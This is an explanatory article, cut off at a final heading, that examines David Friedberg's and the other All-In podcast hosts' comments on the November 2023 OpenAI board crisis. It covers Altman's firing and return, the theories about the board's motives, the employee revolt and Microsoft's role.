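# David Friedberg on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

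## The firing, the return and where Friedberg spoke about them

David Friedberg is an American entrepreneur and investor in science companies, and one of the four hosts of *All-In*, a weekly podcast on technology, markets and politics. On the podcast he discussed the November 2023 crisis at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose board fired chief executive Sam Altman and took him back five days later. Friedberg said very little about why the board fired Altman. He said more about the power the employees had shown, and he said the most three months later, about whether a charity may own a company like OpenAI.

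### Friedberg and the other hosts

Friedberg studied astrophysics at Berkeley and joined Google in 2004 as one of its first thousand employees. Two years later he founded WeatherBill, which sold weather insurance and grew into The Climate Corporation. The seed company Monsanto bought it in 2013 for about $1.1 billion. In 2016 he founded The Production Board, a holding company that starts and finances businesses in food, farming and the life sciences. In November 2023, the month of the OpenAI crisis, he became full-time chief executive of one of them, the plant breeder Ohalo Genetics. He is a host of *All-In*, where he is known as the "Sultan of Science", presents a regular science segment and explains the technical parts of the week's news. So the questions he was asked about OpenAI in December 2023 were about a rumoured technical breakthrough, and hardly any were about boards.

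The other three hosts had closer ties to the people involved than Friedberg did. Jason Calacanis, an angel investor who moderates the show, has known Altman for almost twenty years. When he introduced Altman on the All-In episode *In conversation with Sam Altman*, he recalled that they had both been in the first group of "scouts", who make small investments for the venture firm Sequoia. Altman had also played in the hosts' poker game, and they invited him back before he left the call.

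Chamath Palihapitiya, founder of the investment firm Social Capital, was an early executive at Facebook, where he worked with Adam D'Angelo and Bret Taylor. D'Angelo sat on both the board that fired Altman and the one that replaced it, and Taylor became the new chairman. In Fireflies' *All-In Podcast E155*, an automatic transcript of the episode of 1 December 2023 (the December episode), Palihapitiya says he told friends on the board, whom he does not name, to get good lawyers and good liability insurance. He also praises D'Angelo, his former colleague, in that episode.

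David Sacks, of the venture firm Craft Ventures, is a former PayPal executive who has known Elon Musk since working there. Musk co-founded OpenAI and sued it in 2024. Sacks began his comments on that lawsuit, in All-In's *E169* of 8 March 2024 (the March episode), by warning that the last time he discussed a Musk lawsuit on the show, the one over Twitter, he was deposed for six hours as a result.

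Friedberg's own links are more distant. Alphabet, which owns Google and so competes with OpenAI, helped finance The Production Board. Khosla Ventures, which had backed WeatherBill, was also the first venture firm to invest in OpenAI.

By March 2024 all four hosts also had a financial interest in the AI business. They had invested in a start-up called Definitive Intelligence, whose founder, Sunny Madra, came on the March episode to announce its merger with Groq, which makes chips for running AI models. (The transcript misspells Groq as "Grok", the name of Musk's chatbot.) Groq was then offering its customers open models, which competed with OpenAI's closed ones. There is little sign that the stake influenced Friedberg's opinions, since he spent part of that episode defending OpenAI's decision to keep its models closed.

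### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity funded by donations. In 2019 it added a business, creating what Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2025) describes as a hybrid with capped profits. This structure was meant to raise far more money than donors would give, without handing control to investors.

The nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. was at the top of OpenAI's corporate structure. As a charity, it had no shareholders, so nobody outside could vote out its directors. The directors hired and dismissed the chief executive. Under bylaws dating from January 2016, a majority of them could also remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

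The nonprofit controlled OpenAI Global, LLC, the for-profit company that ran the business, through a managing company that it owned outright. Most of the economic interest in the for-profit company belonged to a holding company, in which the nonprofit, the employees and the investors each had a share. Microsoft had invested directly in the for-profit company in return for a minority interest. Palihapitiya used a reported figure of 49 per cent for that interest when he went through OpenAI's own chart of the structure in the March episode. Even OpenAI's website did not make clear exactly what Microsoft had bought. For a time it called Microsoft a "minority owner", and from December 2023 it described Microsoft's interest as a share of profits only.

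The cap stopped an investor's return at a set multiple of the sum invested, and anything beyond that was to go to the nonprofit. Even the capped return was not guaranteed. In March, one of the hosts read out a passage from the investment agreement that included the words "The partnership may never make a profit". The same passage put the duty to OpenAI's mission ahead of any obligation to generate a profit and left the managers free to spend all the cash flow on research.

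The board also had to decide when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Palihapitiya, who found this duty hard to understand, described it in December as a kill switch on the commercial business. Its effect under the Microsoft agreement was narrower but still large, because Microsoft's rights covered only technology that fell short of AGI.

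The investors had no vote on who ran OpenAI, and Microsoft, the largest of them, had no seat on the board. Altman held no shares. He told the hosts in May 2024 that this was originally because most directors were required to have no financial interest in the company.

The size of the board mattered too. It had shrunk from nine directors to six after the investor Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left. Altman, chairman and president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever remained, along with three directors from outside the company. These were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute. The four directors who wanted Altman gone had a majority of the six, but would have been one vote short on a board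 of nine.

### From 17 to 29 November

- **17 November (Friday).** The board dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. In its announcement OpenAI said that a review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples. The board also took the chairmanship away from Brockman but expected him to stay on as president. He quit within hours, Fortune (2023) reported. Altman took the board's call in a hotel room in Las Vegas, where he had gone for a Formula 1 race.
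- **18 November.** By Altman's account on *All-In*, a couple of directors called him that morning about coming back.
- **19 November.** Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The board instead picked a second interim chief, Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming site Twitch. DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) dates the announcement to the Monday, 20 November.
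- **20 November.** More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, signed it too. Microsoft had by then offered Altman and Brockman a research team of their own.
- **22 November.** OpenAI announced an agreement in principle: Altman would return as chief executive under a new board of three. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would be chairman, and the other two members would be D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.
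- **29 November.** The return became formal when OpenAI published messages from Altman and Taylor to the staff. Murati went back to her old post and Brockman to the presidency, but neither Brockman nor Altman regained a seat on the board. Microsoft received its first place there, as an observer without a vote, according to Time.

Of the six directors who had been in office on the morning of the 17th, only D'Angelo was left.

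### The episodes and their transcripts

The hosts had taken a week off during most of this, so the show has no record of what Friedberg thought while the outcome was still open. They recorded the December episode the day after Altman's formal return. It is mainly an interview with Tucker Carlson, the former Fox News presenter, and OpenAI came up only after Carlson had left the call. Sacks wondered aloud whether the story was already stale. The OpenAI discussion starts at 1:41:49, according to the show notes (All-In's *E155*), and it lasts about 26 minutes. Friedberg speaks at length only once, for just under a minute and a half, and his few other remarks are a sentence or less.

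Fireflies' transcript of that discussion keeps using the label "Tucker Carlson" long after Carlson has left, when the speaker is nearly always Sacks, so quotes taken from it can easily be misattributed. The context makes the error clear. Friedberg says "go ahead, Zach", the software's mistranscription of "Sacks", and a long account of the firing follows under Carlson's name. Later, the speaker labeled Carlson disagrees with Palihapitiya about how firmly Altman was now in charge, and answers Friedberg by name.

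However, at least one line under Carlson's name is Friedberg's. Calacanis asked "Dave" what a reported advance in mathematical reasoning at OpenAI could mean "on a scientific basis". The reply, "I don't know enough", is labelled as Carlson's, and "I'm sorry", one second later, is labelled as Friedberg's. Two of the hosts are called David, but scientific questions on this show go to Friedberg, and the two halves of the answer clearly belong together.

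The speaker is less clear in an exchange six minutes earlier. Calacanis asked Friedberg what he made of the rumours of a breakthrough, and the transcript puts the answer, "No idea, but I can take a shot," under Carlson's name. Sacks may have said the whole line, offering to answer. It is equally possible that Friedberg said "No idea" and Sacks cut in with the rest, which would fit Friedberg's next words, when he lets Sacks speak. Only the audio could show who said what, so the line is poor evidence for what Friedberg knew or thought.

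The sources also differ on who said what at the start. Calacanis had proposed that the drama's three acts were complete and only an epilogue remained. In Fireflies' version, Friedberg answers that "the epilogue is about to drop", Palihapitiya says they are "still in the second act", and Friedberg adds that he does not think it is over by a long shot. All-In Predictions' *E155* (2025), a page that scores the hosts' forecasts against later events, attributes the epilogue line to Calacanis and the second-act line to Friedberg.

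Fireflies' version is more believable here, despite its trouble with Carlson. Moments later, Calacanis turned to Palihapitiya and referred to the second act as something Palihapitiya had been saying, and Palihapitiya ended his answer by placing events "somewhere at the end of act two". The epilogue line begins "I don't know, man" and contradicts what Calacanis had just said, so it would be strange for Calacanis to have said it. In both versions, Friedberg is the one who thought the affair was far from over.

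Friedberg speaks much more in the March episode. The hosts spent the first 45 minutes on Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding purpose, and on what OpenAI meant by AGI. The day the episode was released, OpenAI announced the outcome of an outside law firm's review of the firing and put Altman back on the board. The hosts mentioned neither in their discussion of the lawsuit.

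That transcript comes from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, and doesn't name the speakers. Friedberg's main argument is still easy to find. Calacanis calls on him by name at 8:46, and the speaker who replies talks about a sister's work at the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, then asks whether OpenAI's nonprofit still does any charitable work. About six minutes later, a speaker who is almost certainly Friedberg says that the real question "still remains" and repeats the point. The attributions are weaker in the quick exchanges about AGI towards the end, where two or three hosts trade single lines and nobody uses a name.

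The third recording is Altman's own appearance on the show, released on 10 May 2024. He talked about the firing for several minutes, starting at about the 53rd minute. The published transcript again leaves the speakers unnamed, and Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman* identifies them only by number. When Calacanis later credited Sacks with the questions about the board and about Altman's lack of shares, Sacks replied that he did not think he had been the main person asking, so none of the questions about the firing can safely be attributed to Friedberg. In the hosts' conversation after Altman left, Friedberg answered a question from Calacanis about the prospects for reasoning in AI systems, not about the firing.

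## Why the board acted: Friedberg's reticence and the other hosts' theories

Friedberg offered no theory of the firing in the December episode, though Calacanis gave him two chances to. Calacanis first brought up rumours that OpenAI had made an AGI breakthrough and Altman had kept it from the board. He also mentioned a rumour, from anonymous posts on the message board 4chan, that the new system might break encryption. He called this pure speculation and asked Friedberg whether any of it was possible, but Friedberg let Sacks answer.

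The second opening came when Calacanis asked about mathematical reasoning, and Friedberg declined to answer because he didn't know enough. That was odd for the show's science explainer, since Calacanis had asked him only to assume the rumour was true and say what would follow. Perhaps he hadn't followed the story or didn't want to speculate from a single news report.

When Friedberg did speak at length, he began with an article published that morning about the houses Altman had bought. According to Fireflies' transcript, he said people were digging into Altman's past because the board "wasn't so forthcoming" about what had happened and why, and that they would find "all sorts of new threads". He regretted this, saying that what mattered was "the technology, the progress", not "all the kind of personal people stuff". He then turned to the power of the employees without saying whether he thought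 the board had a good reason to act.

### Sacks's theory about Q*

Sacks was much bolder. He started from a Reuters report that a letter had warned the board about a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") a few days before the firing. Sacks said language models were bad at mathematics because they predict the next word, whereas Q* could supposedly reason through a problem. So far it could only do grade-school maths, but very accurately, and more computing power would improve it. Mathematics underlies physics, chemistry and cryptography, so Sacks saw Q* as a major step towards AGI.

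He linked this to reports that Altman had been in the Middle East, trying to raise billions of dollars for a new chip company. Sacks doubted that the timing was a coincidence, since the chips might be meant for models like Q*. In his account, Sutskever had "a panic or moment of panic" about all this, and the other directors were probably already uneasy about how many ventures Altman was involved in. Calacanis thought this made sense, because a hidden breakthrough and undisclosed deals would both explain the board's complaint about Altman's candour.

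They would, but so would almost anything else Altman might have kept from the directors. Before the hosts recorded the episode, The Verge had also quoted an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing.

Q* was real, and OpenAI developed it into o1, its first "reasoning" model, released in September 2024. So Sacks was right that the technology was important, but that doesn't mean it was the reason for the firing.

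The chip company is not a much better explanation. When Altman came on All-In in May 2024, one of the hosts suggested that the directors hadn't trusted him because of all his outside deals. Altman replied that a chip or device company would belong to OpenAI and that these were "not Sam projects". He said people misunderstood because OpenAI hadn't announced anything yet. Calacanis treated the answer as breaking news. But Altman didn't say what he had told the directors about the chip plans in 2023, so his answer doesn't address a complaint about candour.

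### Should the board have explained itself?

Sacks also argued, independently of Q*, that a board should fire a successful founder only if it has a "smoking gun", and that if it has one it needs to tell people. Each day the directors failed to produce one made it seem less likely that they had one. He guessed that they didn't and that they had been too hasty. Later in the episode he said the directors were incompetent either way, for not explaining their reason if they had a good one, or for acting without one.

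Palihapitiya was less willing to think badly of them. He said that D'Angelo was "not an irrational, emotional person". He also repeated Musk's comment from the day before that Sutskever was an extremely moral person.

The reply came from someone who guessed that the directors "had good reasons to want to act", based on Sutskever's philosophy of AI safety. The speaker said the directors' mistake was not defending those reasons, and that if they were worried about safety, they should have written a manifesto. The transcript puts this reply, like some other lines, under Carlson's name. The speaker was almost certainly Sacks, not Friedberg, since Sacks repeatedly complained that the board hadn't explained itself.

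Sacks's two guesses are hard to reconcile. He first thought that there was no smoking gun and that the board had rushed, but a few minutes later he thought it had good reasons. Both can be true only if a "smoking gun" means a specific piece of misconduct and the good reasons were of some other kind, a distinction he didn't spell out.

Palihapitiya said that a board that replaces a chief executive should tell employees exactly what led to the decision and show them the evidence, so that they can judge whether to stay. Otherwise they will "fill in the blanks with their own conspiracy theories". He was also sure that the story would come out, because the two departing directors had a strong incentive to talk and everyone who joined the new board would have to be told what had happened.

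Calacanis wondered why the directors hadn't simply asked Altman to tell them about his deals in advance. He also suggested, though the others didn't address it, that the firing might have been the right decision for the nonprofit but the wrong one for the employees of the for-profit company, who were about to sell shares.

### Was it effective altruism?

Nobody in the December segment mentioned effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI. Sacks came closest when he said that two of the directors came from nonprofits and were "just not very familiar".

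This is surprising, because effective altruism was one of the most popular explanations in Silicon Valley at the time. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism in an article for The Information. Journalists pointed to Toner's earlier job at Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to the movement, and to McCauley's seat on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's organisations. On this view, the directors thought Altman was developing dangerous technology too fast and used their power to stop him.

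The board, however, had complained about Altman's candour and hadn't mentioned the speed of development. Shear, the second interim chief executive, said publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner and McCauley had only two of the four votes needed, so an explanation based on their connections must also account for the votes of D'Angelo and Sutskever.

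Eighteen months later the hosts did discuss the movement, in the May 2025 All-In episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*. Sacks, by then the White House AI adviser, said a network of organisations funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz wanted global regulation of computing power. Calacanis called the movement's followers "kind of delusional".

Friedberg mostly argued that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. He also responded to Sacks, saying that any major social change leaves a vacuum and that people rush to fill it by claiming to be smarter, more knowledgeable or more moral than everyone else. He added that "fear is a great way of getting into power."

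Friedberg didn't name effective altruism or mention OpenAI's old board. Calacanis made the connection to effective altruism when he summed up the other hosts' opinions. He spoke of people with "god complexes" who think they know how the world should work, and said that effective altruism "falls into that". Friedberg was clearly suspicious of people who use fear of AI to gain authority, but we can't infer from this what he thought of Toner or McCauley, especially in 2023.

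### What those involved have said since

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its review, completed in March 2024, found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and that his conduct "did not mandate" removal, according to All-In Predictions. In its summary of the review, OpenAI also ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances as reasons for the firing.

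This is strong evidence against the Q* theory, but it doesn't fully clear Altman. A board can reasonably dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, even if nothing obliges it to. OpenAI also published only a summary, on behalf of a board that existed because Altman had returned.

Altman was fairly generous about the directors on the podcast that May. He said that not all of them were his "favorite people in the world" and that he strongly disagreed with what they had done. But he respected how seriously they took AGI and had "never once doubted their integrity" or their commitment to making it safe. A host asked whether people from nonprofits had clashed with people from start-ups. Altman began to say that there had always been culture clashes, then broke off. After he left, Sacks claimed a good deal less than he had in December. He said there had clearly been "some sort of culture clash",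 and "We don't really know more than that".

Toner gave her reasons in public later that month. As All-In Predictions summarises them, she said that Altman had failed to tell the board about the launch of ChatGPT, had hidden his ownership of OpenAI's Startup Fund and had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" and provided documentation. The claim about the fund has some outside support, since OpenAI restructured the $175 million fund in April to remove Altman's ownership. So the directors did object to one of Altman's outside interests, as Sacks had suspected, but Sacks had a different business in mind.

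More details came from a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the board before the firing, which drew heavily on information from Murati. Sutskever discussed the memo in May 2026, when he testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" and had been thinking about removing Altman for at least that long. Reuters also reported that the board had asked him for the memo and that he had talked with Murati about removing Altman "for a long time".

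This is hard to reconcile with a sudden panic over Q*. Sacks did better on why Sutskever changed sides, guessing that Sutskever didn't care about the money and wanted to keep OpenAI intact. Fortune (2026) reports much the same explanation from Sutskever, who said he signed the letter supporting Altman to try to save the company from destruction.

Murati's recorded testimony was also about Altman's honesty. She said that he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026), and that he had at times deceived her. Toner testified by video that there had been "no one single cause", and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever had helped start the process by bringing Toner his concerns, Click2Houston (2026) reported.

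McCauley also testified that Altman had misled people, according to The Mendocino Voice. Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he agreed with McCauley, Toner, Murati and Sutskever. Altman said he wasn't aware of what they had said but didn't agree. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

These four witnesses aren't independent. Two of them had voted to fire Altman based on evidence from the other two, and their testimony was useful to Musk. Still, they agree on the main complaint, which is also the one in the board's original announcement. Sutskever's evidence is especially hard to dismiss as self-justification, because he regretted his part in the firing and still confirmed what he had written.

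### What is left of the theories

The directors did have reasons, which they had set out in a long document but didn't share. The first half of Sacks's dilemma therefore applies to them: if they had good cause, they should have explained it. But Sacks had imagined a single piece of damning evidence, and a pattern of small deceptions is much harder to explain in a press release. Publishing the evidence would also have exposed Murati, who had supplied much of it and whom the board had just put in charge. This may help explain the board's silence, which was still damaging. Palihapitiya's advice to show staff the evidence would have been good advice, though following it would also have risked exposing Murati.

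The case that effective altruism caused the firing looks weak. Sutskever and Murati supplied the board's evidence against Altman, and most of it was about how he treated colleagues and directors. The movement's ideas may still have made this evidence matter more to Toner and McCauley. Directors who believe AI could be catastrophic have more reason than most to mind being given wrong information about safety.

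Friedberg's forecast of further revelations was correct, and All-In Predictions scores it that way. The scoring is generous, since the site also counts a wrongful-death lawsuit over ChatGPT that is unrelated to the firing. The forecast was also easy to get right, because he didn't say what would come out or when. He expected the revelations to come from people digging into Altman's life, but the most useful material came from former directors and executives, as Palihapitiya had partly foreseen.

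Friedberg's refusal to speculate about Q* has held up better than Sacks's theory, but he deserves only modest credit for it, because he said he didn't know enough about the science, not that he doubted the story. His one opinion about what mattered looks mistaken in hindsight. Altman's houses were irrelevant, but the board did act on "personal people stuff" in the broader sense. The directors were supposed to supervise the technology Friedberg cared about, and they had come to think they couldn't rely on what Altman told them.

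## Employees, money and Microsoft: who decided the outcome

In the December episode Friedberg said one of his biggest takeaways from the crisis was that "the employees basically got their way". They had got together, voted and said what they wanted, and the board had done it. He called this a precedent and compared it to Musk's takeover of Twitter, when Musk "slashed heads" and made other executives think they might cut costs too. Friedberg said it was possible that employees at other companies would now "band together" and make demands more publicly.

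The comparison is about how people learn what they can get away with, but the two cases offer opposite lessons. Musk got rid of most of Twitter's staff and the site kept running, whereas OpenAI's directors came to believe their organisation wouldn't survive a mass departure.

Friedberg's account also needs some correcting. The employees signed a letter rather than voting, and their colleagues, and possibly their returning boss, would see who had signed. They got what they wanted most, Altman's return, but not everything they asked for, since D'Angelo stayed on the board and Altman accepted an investigation.

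### Was the revolt organised?

Sacks answered Friedberg that "this is not a new tactic". He said boards usually respond if more than 90 per cent of employees sign a petition and threaten to set up elsewhere. He thought Altman had run a "textbook" operation and that it would be a mistake to see the revolt as a "spontaneous groundswell". Employees had filled social media with hearts and a slogan about OpenAI being nothing without its people. Sacks saw coercion behind these gentle messages. Palihapitiya also saw coordination in the identical messages, but he admired it, calling it "extremely well managed".

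Friedberg said only "Right" and "Yeah" to all this, which may have been agreement or just politeness.

In a blog post quoted in *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI* (Rogelberg, 2025), Altman thanked Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, and the investor Ron Conway, who "worked around the clock for days" to help him. He doubted that OpenAI would have held together without them. His first thought had been to found another AI company with Brockman, so he doesn't seem to have planned a campaign to return from the start. Chesky and Conway helped to talk him out of founding the new company.

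Sacks was right that the staff response was organised, but the organisers drew on real anger among employees. By Friday night OpenAI's head of research and a handful of other researchers had quit. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign, according to court filings reviewed by GeekWire.

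### The share sale

Palihapitiya thought the explanation was mostly money. He said the "economically rational decision" for the employees was to bring Altman back, because that saved a secondary sale (a sale of existing shares to outside investors) at an $86 billion valuation.

OpenAI's employees held "profit participation units" rather than shares. These units entitled them to part of the company's future profits, and investors occasionally offered to buy some of them. In November 2023 the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading such an offer, due to close at the beginning of December. Fortune (2023) reported that the money had not yet arrived and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

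The sums were large even for ordinary staff. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises a Business Insider report that put typical starting salaries at $300,000, with about $2 million in equity over four years. SemiAnalysis estimated that key employees' units were about to be worth $10 million or more.

Even employees who didn't care much about Altman therefore had a good reason to want him back. If enough colleagues left, the units of those who stayed would be worth very little. Signing also became safer as the list grew, since nobody would want to be one of the few holdouts if Altman returned. In Sohail's account, one employee said that Altman wasn't the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. Others said they felt pressure to sign.

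Friedberg made his one financial comment on the crisis while the hosts were joking about the slogan "We are nothing without our team." Palihapitiya said the slogan was also a formula in an Excel spreadsheet, and Friedberg added, "The enterprise value equals zero." Enterprise value is the value of a whole business to everyone with a claim on it, including lenders.

A value of zero was an exaggeration, because OpenAI would still have had its models, its customers and a famous product. But investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion mainly for models it had yet to build, and it needed its researchers to build them. Some investors did consider writing their stakes down to zero that weekend.

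Money explains the letter overall better than it explains why each person signed it. Sutskever had one of the largest stakes in the company and voted to fire Altman anyway. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, cites text messages in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, put the cost of paying employees for their equity at $25 billion without Sutskever and $29 billion with his vested units. That makes Sutskever's share about $4 billion. His vote despite that stake fits Sacks's view that he wasn't motivated by money.

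Palihapitiya also predicted that the valuation would hold and the sale would go ahead. According to All-In Predictions, the sale went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of $86 billion.

### Why the threat was credible

The employees' threat to quit had a weakness, because anyone who carried it out would lose the payout that the letter was supposed to protect. The directors seem to have noticed this. On 21 November, The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that they were prepared to test whether people would leave.

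Microsoft made that test much riskier. Friedberg offered no view of Microsoft in the December segment, but Sacks said the threat to the board was that Altman would move to Microsoft and take the whole company with him.

Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019 in return for a licence to OpenAI's technology and some control over its structure. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 gave the investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", including mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. Investors voted in proportion to the money they had contributed, and Microsoft's 85 per cent share gave it an effective veto.

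Microsoft learned of the firing only when Murati phoned Scott and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

Nadella texted Altman early the next morning that he had "one idea". By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that it could "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman replied "kk".

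On Sunday night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, and OpenAI staff used this as leverage in their letter. Gulf News quoted the letter as saying, "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees." Scott then publicly promised to match their pay.

Microsoft estimated that taking on the team would cost roughly $25 billion, the same as Lightcap's lower figure. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged at the Musk trial that he had offered up to $29 billion. Siegler compares these sums with a $29 billion valuation of OpenAI from earlier in 2023, which would make them the price of nearly the whole company. The pending sale valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so $25 billion was about 29 per cent, a more plausible figure for what the employees held.

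It is doubtful that employees would have gone to Microsoft. Current and former employees told Business Insider that the threat to move was a bluff. Microsoft's promise to match their pay was only verbal, and one current employee said that nobody wanted to work there.

But the directors couldn't know that. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us". She said it had "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat and given Altman more leverage to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). This account is convenient for Toner because it makes the board's retreat look less like a failure of nerve. It is still persuasive, since the offer removed the main reason to think the employees would stay.

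The employees had options besides Microsoft. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reports that Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, also offered to match their pay. Altman and Brockman had begun planning a new company too. In an interview described in Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, Brockman says they designed this backup company, "Phoenix", at Altman's house the morning after the firing. But a start-up would have had to find money and computing power, while Microsoft already had both, along with rights to the technology the staff had been working on.

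### What Microsoft wanted

Nadella denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. He said he feared the staff would leave for competitors or start one of their own. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. During the crisis, he had also said publicly that Microsoft was open to the staff staying or moving, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI crumbles in just three days* (2023).

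This is believable, because Microsoft would have done reasonably well either way. Hiring all of OpenAI's employees would have been expensive and would probably have drawn scrutiny from regulators, so Nadella had good reason to prefer rescuing OpenAI.

On 21 November Altman asked Nadella and Scott about possible directors for the new board, and they rejected some. Scott's response to one was "Strong strong no." Nadella testified that he had objected to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their links to Microsoft's competitors.

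Musk's lawyers presented this as Microsoft choosing the charity's board. Nadella said Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. His influence had limits. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 candidates and that none of them was among the first choices. Smith called it "too risky" to leave Altman's future to Summers, but Summers still got a seat. Even so, Altman asked the Microsoft executives "can you guys live with it?" before the deal was done, and he probably didn't ask the other investors the same question.

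Microsoft's new observer seat made it less likely to be surprised again, but without a vote it still couldn't stop a decision. By early December, competition authorities in Britain and the United States were looking into Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying the new board had made enough progress that the seat was no longer needed. The British authority ended its inquiry in March 2025 after concluding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

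Friedberg leaves all of this out when he describes employees demanding something and the board giving in. The staff forced the outcome, but they could do so because Microsoft, a company worth trillions of dollars, had offered to pay for their exit.

### Has anyone followed the precedent?

Sacks was right that the tactic was old. In 2014 the board of Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, fired its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas. Workers stopped deliveries, customers stayed away, and after two months the relatives who had opposed Demoulas sold him their shares. Like OpenAI's researchers, these workers could bring the business to a halt, even though they had no rare skills and no rich company waiting to hire them.

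Later events at Market Basket were less encouraging for employees. In May 2025 the board suspended Demoulas and accused him of planning another stoppage. It fired him that September, and this time the shops stayed open.

Staff pressure has had mixed results at Google. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2024 employees held sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract. Both disputes were about what the company sold rather than who ran it, so they are only a loose test of Friedberg's idea.

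There is no well-known case since 2023 of employees at another AI company forcing a board to take back its chief executive. Dissenting staff at OpenAI have also had much less power since then. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its long-term safety team, resigned in May 2024, and Leike publicly criticized the company's priorities. OpenAI dissolved the team. Former employees, who could no longer threaten to resign, appealed to California's attorney general to stop OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional business, as Goldman reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*.

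Conditions at OpenAI in 2023 were unusually favorable for an employee revolt. Its researchers were very hard to replace, nearly all the staff stood to gain from the same sale within weeks, and Microsoft could employ them on much the same technology. The board had also given them no reason to take its side. Few companies meet all these conditions, and without them a revolt may fail even if just as many employees support it.

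Buyers may have learned more from the crisis than employees did. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection without buying the company. Siegler argues that the idea came from the plan Microsoft had drawn up for OpenAI, and he points to later, similar deals by Google and Meta. If he's right, OpenAI set a precedent for large companies to hire a start-up's staff without buying the start-up, which is not the precedent Friedberg had in mind.

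### Could the board fire Altman again?

Sacks drew a different lesson from the revolt. He said it was "a foregone conclusion" that the board could never fire Altman again, and "Therefore, he has total control." He then agreed with Calacanis's weaker claim that firing Altman again would take a lot. Sacks expected Altman to consolidate his power within months, since the employees were loyal and the board had no choice. Palihapitiya was less sure the matter was settled, because the new board was unfinished and the government might still object to the structure.

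Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, and in May 2026 he was still chief executive and one of eight directors of the nonprofit. All-In Predictions counts the forecast that he would consolidate control as correct, but calls the one about total control ambiguous. Those ratings seem fair. Altman's control had limits, since OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure in 2025 and kept the nonprofit formally in charge after pressure from state officials.

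It is harder to say whether the board could fire Altman now, because no board has tried since 2023. The directors still have the legal power, but in 2023 they lost any confidence that they could use it and keep the company. That loss depended on conditions that can change. The share sale that united the staff closed long ago, and employees who would leave with Altman in one dispute might not in another. A board with clear evidence of misconduct, a respected successor and Microsoft's support would be in a much stronger position than the 2023 board.

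Altman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI's founders had refused to give Musk control because they felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

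## Whether a charity can own an AI company: Friedberg's cystic fibrosis comparison

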